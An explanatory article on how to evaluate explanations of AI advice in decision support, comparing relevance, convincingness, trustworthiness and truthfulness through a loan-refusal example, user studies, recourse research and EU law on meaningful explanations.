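# How to judge AI explanations in decision support: relevance, convincingness, trustworthiness and truthfulness

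## What an explanation of AI advice is, and four ways to judge it

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for explaining AI outputs to people. Many of these methods are used in decision support, where an AI system takes the details of a case, such as a loan application, a scan or a CV, and gives a prediction or recommendation (the AI advice), and a person makes the final decision. The system often also gives an explanation, an account of why it produced this output for this case. The idea is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a significant explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues recall in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2026).

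Researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation of AI advice good. Some want it to answer the user's question. Others want it to convince the user, to lead people to rely on the advice as much as they should, or to be true. A small example shows that an explanation can meet some of these demands and fail others.

### One refusal, five forms of explanation

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She earns $2,000 a month, has $1,000 in savings and missed a credit-card payment last March. The bank's model starts every applicant at 100 points and deducts one point for each $100 of monthly income below $3,000, one point for each $500 of savings below $5,000, and 25 points for a missed payment in the past two years. It recommends the loan if the applicant has at least 70 points left. The woman loses 10 points for income, 8 for savings and 25 for the missed payment. That leaves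 57, so the model recommends refusal, and a loan officer makes the final decision. Real credit models are usually much harder to read, but this one is simple enough that anyone can check an explanation against the arithmetic.

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on the output. Here the numbers are −25 for the missed payment, −10 for income and −8 for savings, measured against an applicant with no deductions. If the model is opaque, a second program has to estimate these numbers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of estimators for models that read text. Some delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Others use the gradient (how fast the output changes with the input), and still others fit a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near the case being explained.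 Shapley values, which come from game theory, credit each input with what it adds across different combinations of the other inputs.

A rationale is cruder and only identifies a set of important inputs. The missed payment and the income are enough for one rationale, since those two deductions alone bring the score down to 65. The missed payment and the savings are enough for another, since they bring it down to 67. Both rationales are correct, so whoever chooses which one to show has some power. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that shows an applicant an explanation based on income, job tenure and loan size, but withholds an equally correct explanation that the applicant would have got the loan if they had been a man.

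That last example is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the case that would have changed the advice. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives a standard illustration in which a bank refused an applicant a loan on an annual income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. The woman with 57 points would have passed without the missed payment (82 points), or with a monthly income of $3,000 and savings of $2,500 (exactly 70).

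Counterfactuals are harder to interpret than they look. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000, who learns that a balance of $14,000 would secure the loan. She might reasonably plan to earn an extra $5,000 a year, save it, and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will have changed along with her balance, and a complex model may not treat the new combination as she expects.

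A language model that reads the application as text can offer two more forms of explanation. One is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave its answer (*the recent missed payment, together with a modest income, suggests a high risk of default*). The other is a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that the model generates before the answer. Both are pleasant to read, but as Sun warns, an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process that produced the decision.

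### Four explanations that come apart

The form of an explanation settles little about its quality. Here are four explanations that the bank's system might give for the same refusal, the first three written for the applicant and the last for the loan officer:

- *Your savings are too low. Raise them to $5,000 and the system will recommend your loan.*
- *After a full review of your financial profile against our responsible-lending standards, the system found that this loan does not suit your present circumstances.*
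- *If you had not missed a payment last March, the system would have recommended your loan.*
- *The missed payment last March accounts for 25 of the 43 points deducted. Without it the score would be 82 and the advice would be to approve.*

The sentence about savings is relevant. Relevance is how far an explanation addresses what this user needs to know for this decision, and the applicant has to decide what to do next. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) separates the question of why the bank refused an applicant from the question of what she can do differently. Telling her that her credit score was too low answers the first question but gives her nothing to act on. The savings sentence addresses the second, but it is false, because with $5,000 saved she would have 65 points and would be refused again.

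The sentence about the full review is meant to convince. Convincingness is how far an explanation leads people to accept the advice or find the reasons good. Researchers on recommender systems tend to call it persuasiveness, and those on language models tend to call it plausibility, though Sun uses "plausibility" to mean something closer to "coherent and understandable" than to "accepted". It would take an experiment to find out whether this sentence convinces anyone. Its tone is right, but it tells applicants nothing about their own case, since the bank could send it to everyone it turns down, whatever the reason.

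Truthfulness combines factuality, which is whether an explanation's statements are true, with faithfulness (or fidelity), which is whether the explanation accurately represents how the model reached its output. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) calls the two together "broad truthfulness" and illustrates each failure with a film recommendation. A system recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people who liked James Bond films also liked it, but the explanation credits the spy hero. This explanation is factual, because the film does have a spy hero, but unfaithful. Another explanation, which recommends the film to a fan of *Casino Royale* because it is "also in Paris", is not factual.

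The sentence about March passes on both counts and also answers the applicant's question about why the bank said no. But it is useless for deciding what to do now, because she cannot go back and make the payment.

A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output, but the model's basis for that output may or may not be a good reason. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and note that people who ask the first often expect an answer to the second. A model can predict repayment well from proxies that don't affect whether somebody repays.

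In a variation on the example of the note to the loan officer, the file contains a letter in which the card company admits that the March payment arrived on time and that a clerk recorded it as missed. The model has no access to the letter. The note shows that the refusal depends on the missed-payment entry alone, so the officer overrules the model and grants the loan.

This is the kind of case people have in mind when they ask for trustworthy explanations. Trustworthiness means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. People who ask for it in explanations usually want appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) similarly say in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* that explanations should help users detect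 when to trust a system's predictions and when not to. The officer's note does this by making the refusal *less* convincing. However, the note is not fully truthful, because it faithfully reports the model's deduction for a missed payment that never happened.

So an explanation can have any one of these qualities without the others, but nothing in the example makes them conflict. The bank could tell the applicant that, even with the missed payment on record, $3,000 a month and $2,500 in savings would have been enough. That explanation would be relevant, faithful and quite possibly convincing.

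### Why the vocabulary is confused

Few papers use only four terms to judge explanations. In spring 2025 the philosopher and computer scientist Timo Speith presented early results from a literature review at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. According to the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*, edited by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, he had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications, including synonyms and overlapping terms.

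Earlier attempts to organize the list produced different results. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* has 12 properties. Löfström and colleagues reduced the criteria in 15 surveys to 11 groups and found no agreed threshold for any of them, so a researcher can show that one method beats another without knowing whether either is good enough. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examines 82 user studies and includes a framework with 30 properties. *Unifying VXAI* sorts the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups.

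Some of this is disagreement over words. Löfström and colleagues group trust, calibrated trust, appropriate trust and reliance together, although they note that an explanation method can create high trust but low appropriate trust. Stumpf and colleagues insist on separating trust, which is an attitude or a relationship, from reliance, which is something people do. They also prefer "fidelity" to "faithfulness", because "faithfulness" sounds like a matter of belief.

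At the same seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI proposed defining an explanation as a construction that conveys a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, whether or not it reflects what the model did. The explanation is faithful if the model, when queried, affirms the facts and inferences in it. By that standard, an explanation could be faithful and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer, which most others who use the word want to rule out.

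Another source of confusion is the gap between a property and the metric, or number, meant to measure it. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys and lists recurring problems. Researchers introduce metrics without stating which property they target, and they rarely acknowledge when two metrics for the same property disagree. A reader who sees a high score for "quality" may therefore be unable to tell which property was measured.

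Researchers could have settled some of these questions by asking users more often. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* covers more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in five involved users in the evaluation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which researchers claimed in 97% of the works that explanations serve users, but most of those works included no user study.

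### Advice, explanation, system

Much of the confusion clears up once it is clear whether someone is judging the advice, the explanation or the system. The advice can be right or wrong in a particular case. The explanation can be relevant, convincing or true whether or not the advice is right. For example, the sentence about savings gave a false reason for a refusal that followed the bank's rules, while the officer's note gave a faithful account of a refusal based on an error. The system has a record over many cases. A model that is right 95 times in 100 may deserve considerable trust, but it will still be wrong about some applicants.

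Speith made the related point at Dagstuhl that a study of "understanding" should specify whether it tests understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) adds a distinction between an explanation's properties and its effects on users, which matters for measurement.

A loan-approval experiment shows how easily a rating of an AI system can be mistaken for a rating of its individual recommendations. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants decided 15 cases with each AI system and then filled in separate questionnaires on their trust and on the quality of the explanations. Average trust was 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. People clearly felt differently about the systems, but we can't tell from the trust score alone whether they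 were right to accept any particular recommendation.

### Where the four views come from

The criteria have separate histories, which helps explain why their supporters misunderstand each other. Persuasion was an early one. According to Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), the builders of expert systems such as MYCIN named it as a purpose of explanations, along with debugging, education and acceptance. Research on recommender systems extended the list. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff distinguish seven aims, including persuasiveness (convincing users to try or buy) and effectiveness (helping them make good decisions), and warn that persuasiveness can reduce effectiveness. In their own experiments with films and cameras, explanations tailored to users' tastes surprisingly made people worse at judging the items, though they may have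 enjoyed those explanations more.

Relevance as a criterion draws mostly on the psychology and philosophy of explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and criticized most XAI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Miller found that people ask why one thing happened *instead of* another, and that they expect one or two selected causes rather than the full list. They also treat explaining as part of a conversation, in which the explainer takes account of what the listener already believes.

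The concept of faithfulness comes mainly from interpretable machine learning, where researchers worry that a second program's explanation of an opaque model may be wrong about that model. Appropriate reliance comes from research on how people work with machines, where researchers focus less on the text of an explanation than on what the person does after reading it.

There are therefore four ways to judge the short explanation on a loan officer's screen: by whether it answers the user's question, gives reasons people accept, leads to the right amount of reliance, or is true. Most researchers would like all four, but they disagree about which to give up when an explanation cannot do everything, and about what would count as evidence. One dispute is whether more convincing explanations lead to better decisions or just to more agreement with the machine. Another is whether anyone can measure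 faithfulness, since the tests for it produce conflicting results. Factuality is hard to check in lending because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and many other decisions have no agreed right answer. Asking people what they think of an explanation is much cheaper than finding out how it affects their decisions, so it matters a lot whether the ratings predict the effects.

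## Relevance: does the explanation answer the user's question?

Suppose the applicant with 57 points has a neighbour who also missed a card payment last year but got a loan from the same bank. He earns $3,000 a month and has $2,500 in savings, so he kept exactly 70 points. She asks the loan officer why the bank refused her and not him, and the officer replies that she missed a payment. That is true, and she lost more points for it than for anything else. But the neighbour also lost 25 points for his missed payment, so it can't explain why the bank treated them differently. She needed to be told that he earns more and has saved more.

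People who put relevance first see an explanation as an answer to someone's question. In their view, a true cause that is irrelevant to the question explains nothing to the person who asked it.

### The case for putting relevance first

The view owes a lot to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people treat conversation as a joint effort and expect one another to follow certain maxims. Miller lists four: quality (don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for), quantity (give as much information as the other person needs and no more), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). The psychologist Denis Hilton later applied these maxims to explanation. He distinguished finding out why something happened from explaining it to someone, which means closing a gap in that person's knowledge. Explainers should therefore leave out causes the listener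 already knows, however important.

Miller brought these ideas to AI. When people ask why one thing happened instead of another, Miller calls the alternative the foil. An explanation answers their question by giving the causes that differ between the two. In the loan example, the foil is the neighbour's result. Often people don't state a foil, so the system has to infer one. Miller suggests using the normal case. A patient whom a model diagnoses with glaucoma would then learn how they differ from typical people without the disease.

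Psychologists have some evidence that people explain things to each other this way. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then told another person why he had done it. Some thought the listener already knew about George, and others thought the listener already knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants gave whichever cause they thought the listener didn't already know.

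Irrelevant facts can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the description included irrelevant details about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both directions. The effect disappeared in a later study when the researchers told participants that the details had been picked at random. Apparently people assume that whatever someone chooses to tell them must matter. None of this work involved AI, but it suggests that a bank that adds true but irrelevant facts to its explanation will weaken the effect of the relevant ones.

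There is also an argument for relevance that doesn't depend on experiments. Even the bank's simple arithmetic can be correctly explained by a feature attribution or by any number of counterfactuals. Because all of these are true, choosing among them requires another criterion, and relevance to the user's question is the obvious one.

### Measuring relevance

The easiest method is to ask users whether the explanation gave them the information they needed, but they may not be able to tell. The applicant might give the highest rating to the statement that she should raise her savings to $5,000, and learn that it was false only when she reapplied.

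An evaluator can instead write down the question, including the foil, and check whether the explanation mentions a difference between the two cases. "You missed a payment" fails this check for the question about the neighbour, and "he earns more" passes. This works well when the user has stated the question fully, but when they only asked "why?", the evaluator has to guess the foil too.

An evaluator can also judge whether each reason in an explanation bears on the conclusion. If the decision follows known rules, a program can do this exactly. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, computes the share of the cited facts that belong to some genuine reason for the decision. An explanation of the loan refusal that cited the missed payment, the income and the applicant's postcode would score two out of three. Without known rules, people have to judge the relevance of each reason,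 much as they do with the scales researchers use to rate arguments.

The most developed method is a prediction test, which researchers call simulatability. A person sees the model's answer in one case, with or without an explanation, and predicts its answer in a related case. If the explanation improves the predictions, the person has learned something from it about how the model behaves.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used Grice's maxims to build the related cases. They started from a set of yes/no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each of 28 participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without and then with its self-explanation. Language models wrote three of the seven sets of follow-ups. For the other four, Hong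 and Roth changed the original question in ways that correspond to the maxims. Changing "all" to "some", for example, tests quantity. The participants' accuracy on each set of 100 predictions was as follows:

| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds context | An animal becomes a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Swaps a key term | A car becomes a sports car | 76% | 80% |
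| Changes a quantity word | All birds become some birds | 82% | 84% |
| Overturns an assumption | The king of France becomes a president | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

After reading the explanations, participants predicted only two percentage points more accurately overall, and some of that gain may come from having a second look at the question. Yet their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations also made predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

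Hong and Roth also gave the test to language models acting as judges. The explanations raised a weaker judge's score by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, far more than they raised people's scores. But on the items that people also answered, a judge made the same prediction as the human only about 60% of the time. Researchers who use language models to stand in for users would therefore greatly overestimate how much explanations help users.

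The study provides less evidence about relevance than its use of Grice might suggest. The maxims shaped the follow-up questions, but the study didn't compare explanations that follow the maxims with explanations that break them. The prediction test also covers only what the model would answer if the case were different, while a loan officer mostly wants to know whether to follow the advice in this case. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, point out that the test can't show whether an explanation reveals how uncertain the model is, which the officer needs to know.

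### Different uses, different criteria

If relevance means answering the user's question, what makes an explanation good should depend on what the user is trying to do. Liao and colleagues tested this with 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers who had investing experience. Participants rated the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5 for several purposes, including supporting a decision, judging what a system can do and auditing a model.

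The ratings changed with the purpose. For auditing, faithfulness was clearly the highest-rated criterion at 4.66, and completeness (whether the explanation covers everything the model uses) got 4.28. For decision support, completeness fell to 3.34, and the top criterion was whether the explanation conveys the AI's uncertainty, at 4.31. Ease of understanding rose from 3.60 to 4.07. This makes sense, since an auditor has time to study the whole model, while a loan officer has one file to deal with. The experts' ratings did not differ detectably across the five applications they considered, which included loans, hiring and medical diagnosis, but the sample was small.

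Experts and users also disagreed on some points. Users rated personalization (whether the explanation suits their needs and preferences) 3.88 overall, while experts rated it 3.14. Researchers who rely on their own sense of what users want may therefore miss something users value, as Miller complained about the field.

However, these results give little support for putting relevance first. Relevance was not on the list, but the three closest criteria all ranked in the lower half overall: helping the user decide what to do next (3.72), personalization (3.54) and giving only necessary information (3.22), which came last. Faithfulness ranked highest (4.31). The low rating for brevity seems to conflict with Miller's finding that people expect one or two selected causes. One possible reason is that people who imagine a scenario ask for more information than they would read in practice. Liao and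 colleagues caution that opinions about imagined uses may not match how people perceive and use real explanations.

### When a correct reason gives bad advice

People whom a bank or benefits office has turned down often most want to know what to change. A correct reason may not tell them. In the loan example, one correct rationale for the refusal is the missed payment together with the income. The applicant can't undo the missed payment, so she raises her income to $3,000 a month and reapplies. She now has 67 points, but the bank refuses her again because the other correct rationale, the missed payment together with the savings, still holds.

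Arunkumar V studies this failure in systems of explicit rules and gives an exact condition for it. A reason, in this account, is a set of facts that is enough to produce the refusal when no smaller part of the set would be. Changing the facts that an explanation cites can reverse the decision only if they include at least one changeable fact from every reason. The applicant's two rationales are both reasons. She can't change the missed payment, so she needs advice that covers both income and savings.

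Arunkumar V calls an explanation that meets this condition recourse-valid, and tests for it in seven rule systems. Four control access to computer systems, and three encode US eligibility rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above $100,000 and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The language model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that the family's assets were too high, but if the family had spent down its assets and reapplied, the agency would have refused it again because of the home.

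Such cases are common in rules of this kind. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had two or more reasons, citing one correct reason was almost never enough. Arunkumar V also had 20 language models write explanations of 420 refusals. For refusals with several reasons, explanations from small open models (8 to 21 billion parameters) were recourse-valid between 23% and 70% of the time, and those from frontier models between 92% and 99%. The frontier models' average fell to 84% for refusals with four or more independent reasons.

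When a refusal has several reasons, checking that the cited ones are correct does not show whether acting on the explanation would work. Arunkumar V scored checks on how well they ranked recourse-valid explanations, which would work if acted on, above the others. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A check for a genuine reason scored 0.93 on the small models' explanations when a refusal had only one reason, but 0.49 across all the models when it had several. Language models acting as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were true (0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the strongest judge, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97, but another scored only 0.67.

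Surprisingly, telling three small models to say exactly what the person should change barely helped, while telling models to name every rule behind the refusal brought gains of 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because it only requires that some change to the cited facts would lead to approval. When Arunkumar V applied the specific changes that the three small models proposed, between 17% and 21% of the explanations led to approval.

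The study did not involve human readers, and exact rules are easier to check than a statistical model, but it still makes a strong case for judging advice by its result. It also shows that sometimes the right answer is that nothing will help. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of possible refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by any change within the applicant's control.

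### The right to a meaningful explanation in EU law

US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and EU law gives people a right to a "meaningful" explanation of a wider range of decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what "meaningful" requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

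The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judges found that some language versions of this phrase stress usefulness or relevance, while others stress importance or intelligibility, and decided that all these meanings count. A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, using relevant information in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is good enough. But a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

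The Court therefore asks for both relevance and faithfulness. Its stated purpose is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which is different from helping them get approved next time. An applicant who learns only that she needs a higher income and more savings can plan for her next application, but she can't dispute a missed payment that she doesn't know the bank counted.

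This right already applies, but only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. That covers more decisions than the wording suggests. According to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract. A bank whose officers really weigh each case themselves is probably outside the rule.

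Article 86 of the EU AI Act would cover that bank. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and so includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. So the applicant could ask how much the officer relied on the model, which a feature attribution would not tell her.

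The start date of this right is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for obligations on Annex III systems. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right has therefore applied since August 2026. However, Chapter III contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the right covers nothing until those rules apply.

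### The useful falsehood

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it lends only to people who earn at least $3,000 a month and have at least $2,500 in savings. She meets both targets, reapplies and gets the loan. The explanation answered her question and the advice worked, but the bank has no such rule. It would have approved her with her original income and savings if she had not missed a payment. If we judge an explanation only by whether it serves the user, it is hard to fault this one.

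Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, distinguishes two kinds of theory of explanation. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question, whether or not anyone understands it, while pragmatic theories define it as a good answer to give to a particular audience. Kim prefers pragmatic theories for AI but admits that they invite deception. If the aim were just to get more oncologists to trust a model's diagnoses, hypnotizing them would be acceptable. The same worry applies to Miller's suggestion that simpler explanations may increase trust more than more likely ones do.

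One reply is that relevance was never meant to replace truth. Grice's maxim of quality forbids people from saying what they believe is false, and anyone who adopts his maxim of relation can adopt this one too. It excludes the bank's invented rule, but does less to prevent honest mistakes, such as when a bank passes on a wrong explanation from a program it trusts.

Kim replies with a test that has three conditions. The audience must be able to answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different, they must not be getting the answers right by luck, and the explanation must be "reasonably accurate". The invented rule fails the first condition if someone asks the applicant what would have happened without the missed payment, because she would wrongly predict another refusal. But if the questions cover only her plan to earn and save more, she will get them all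 right. The accuracy condition must then exclude the invented rule, and that condition requires truth, although only loosely. Kim wants it loose so that a teacher can show small children a picture of humans descending from apes, which is wrong in detail but helps them grasp evolution.

An explanation can be relevant and true but still leave out something the user needs to know. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, also think that an explanation should solve the puzzle that made someone ask for it. In their example, a bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got a loan if she earned €100,000. This is true and tells her where her expectations went wrong, but it may also be true that a man earning €50,000 would have got the loan. They therefore add a fairness condition, which requires an adequate explanation to expose biases that might harm the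 person who asked.

These replies all give up the purely user-centred standard, and I think they are right to.

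## Convincingness: does the explanation give reasons people accept?

A true and relevant explanation of good advice may still fail to convince the user. Suppose a model grades brain tumours correctly in 90% of cases, while a surgeon working alone gets 80% right. If the surgeon never believes the model, it doesn't help her patients. People who put convincingness first argue from cases like this that advice helps only if someone acts on it, and that a surgeon is unlikely to act on advice if the reasons for it seem bad to her.

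They can also point to how we treat human experts. A surgeon who asks a colleague for a second opinion wants reasons she can check against the scan and what she already knows, not a report on what happened in the colleague's brain. Similarly, an appeal court examines whether a judge's written reasons support the ruling, and mostly ignores how the judge actually reached it. If such reasons are enough from human experts, it is not obvious why an AI system has to provide more.

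### Explanations as arguments

Peter Clark views explanations as arguments. According to Stumpf and colleagues' summary of his talk, his group has a language model write a chain of statements in which each conclusion follows from the facts before it, and then queries the model about each link.

For the loan refusal, the chain might be that people who recently missed a payment default more often, that this applicant missed one last March, that she has little income or savings, and that the loan is therefore riskier than most. The officer can challenge any link. If the conclusion turns out to be wrong, the bank's engineers can look for the bad fact or inference and try to correct the model.

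Clark judges such explanations by four criteria: whether the facts are correct, whether the reasoning is accurate, whether the user can follow it, and whether it helps the user predict the system's answers to other questions. A chain can meet the first three without showing why the model made its decision. Suppose the model had refused the woman because of her sex. The chain would be just as sound, and an officer who only wanted to know whether the refusal was justified would still learn most of what they needed, but an auditor looking for discrimination would learn nothing. Clark's fourth criterion could expose the problem if someone thought to ask about a man with the same file, because anyone who believed the chain would wrongly predict that the system would refuse him too.

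### Agreement, persuasion and changes of mind

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans. Researchers measure at least three different things under the name plausibility.

The easiest way to measure convincingness is to check whether an explanation agrees with human reasons. People mark the parts of a case they think matter, such as words in a review or the tumour on a scan, and a program calculates how far the features in the explanation overlap with the marked ones. A common score is intersection over union, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Suppose an experienced loan officer marks the missed payment, the income and the applicant's years in her job. A correct feature attribution for the bank's model highlights the missed payment, the income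 and the savings. Two features are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. An explanation that named her years in the job instead of her savings would get a perfect 3/3, even though the model doesn't use her years in the job. *How good is my story?* (2024) includes a version of this measure that compares written explanations with a set of reference narratives.

Researchers can ask people how persuasive they find an explanation. In a pairwise comparison, users see two explanations of the same output and say which convinces them more. Each explanation's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Evaluators may also use a detailed marking scheme. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) provides one that lets them mark down a justification if its evidence seems implausible, although the scheme is not intended as a test of truth.

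Neither measure shows whether anyone changed their mind. To find out, researchers have to record people's decisions before and after they see the advice, and count how many of those who disagreed with it switch. They also need a comparison group that sees the advice without an explanation, because advice alone can change people's decisions. If 20 of 100 officers who disagree switch after seeing the advice alone, and 35 of another 100 switch after seeing it with an explanation, the explanation has raised the switching rate by 15 percentage points. This measure comes closest to what the case for convincingness is about, but it also counts a switch to wrong advice as a success.

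*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth et al., 2017) divides the quality of an argument into cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness. A cogent argument has acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. An effective argument persuades its audience. A reasonable argument helps resolve the issue, which includes answering the objections people are likely to raise.

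The loan file contains a letter in which the card company admits that the March payment was on time. An argument for refusal that cites the March payment as missed may be effective with an officer who hasn't read the letter. But it isn't cogent, because its main premise is false, and it isn't reasonable, because it ignores the obvious objection. Ratings and switch rates mostly measure effectiveness, while Clark's tests of facts and reasoning are closer to measuring cogency.

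### Turning numbers into stories

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tried to make technical explanations more convincing by having GPT-4 rewrite them as short narratives. For one kind of story, they gave GPT-4 the details of a case and a SHAP value (an estimate of a Shapley value) for each input, then asked for a plausible, fluent story about the inputs with the largest values. They limited the stories to eight sentences and asked for a summary at the end, partly because a summary can make a narrative more persuasive.

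When 66 lay readers judged whether a story was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction, they answered yes in 93.2% of cases. In the journal version of *Tell Me a Story!*, over 78% also found stories written from counterfactuals convincing. But the 93.2% doesn't show that people found stories more convincing than raw explanations, because these readers saw the inputs and the story without the SHAP plot. The sample question Martens and colleagues print also states whether the prediction was correct, so readers were judging whether a story made sense of a known outcome, which is easier than deciding whether to accept advice.

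Another survey did compare GPT-4's explanations with people's own. The 82 participants saw images that a model had misclassified, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile, and wrote down why they thought it had made the mistake. They then compared their explanation with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 was told which part of the image changed the model's answer if blurred, participants found its explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. Without this information, the figure was 66.8%. Martens and colleagues tested both figures against 50%, but they counted ties in GPT-4's favour, so choosing at random between "more", "equally" and "less" convincing would have produced about 67%.

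The most informative survey tested whether 68 lay people understood explanations of credit assessments. With stories, 83.8% picked the right summary of the reasons for the model's decision, compared with 33.8% with SHAP plots. Stories also helped them predict how changes to two inputs would affect the decision (64.7% against 48.5%). On a third question, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

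The stories had no visible effect on decisions. When participants were asked to decide as a bank employee, 44.1% made the same decision as the model with either format, and nobody scored whether those decisions were good. In a later experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), narratives increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. People's impressions of the stories' speed were also unreliable. In the study by Martens and colleagues, 72.1% of participants preferred the stories for speed, but participants took 10.6% longer on average to answer questions with them.

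A story can also read well and be wrong. In the credit example from Martens and colleagues, the applicant lives in their own house in the story but rents according to the file. Martens and colleagues describe these stories as understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed, but five of the data scientists they surveyed complained that the stories contained assumptions that weren't necessarily correct.

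### The case against plausibility

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, want researchers to stop choosing and tuning explanation methods for their plausibility. They define plausibility as the similarity between an AI explanation and a human one, whether a program calculates it or a person judges it. By their count, plausibility was the most common criterion among the 181 papers in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* with at least one quantitative evaluation, and 62 of those papers used it. They identify eight reasons for using it and reject them all.

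Two of the reasons come from ordinary life. People judge one another's explanations by plausibility, so human explanations seem the natural standard for an AI's. Jin and colleagues reply that we can judge a colleague this way only because we assume that the stated reasons played a part in the decision and that good reasons tend to go with good decisions. For an AI explanation, both assumptions need to be tested. An explanation should also serve as a check on the model, much as peer review does for a paper, and rewarding plausibility favors explanations that hide the model's faults. And because the explanation is about the model, it is correct only if it matches what the model did, which a human's reasons can't show.

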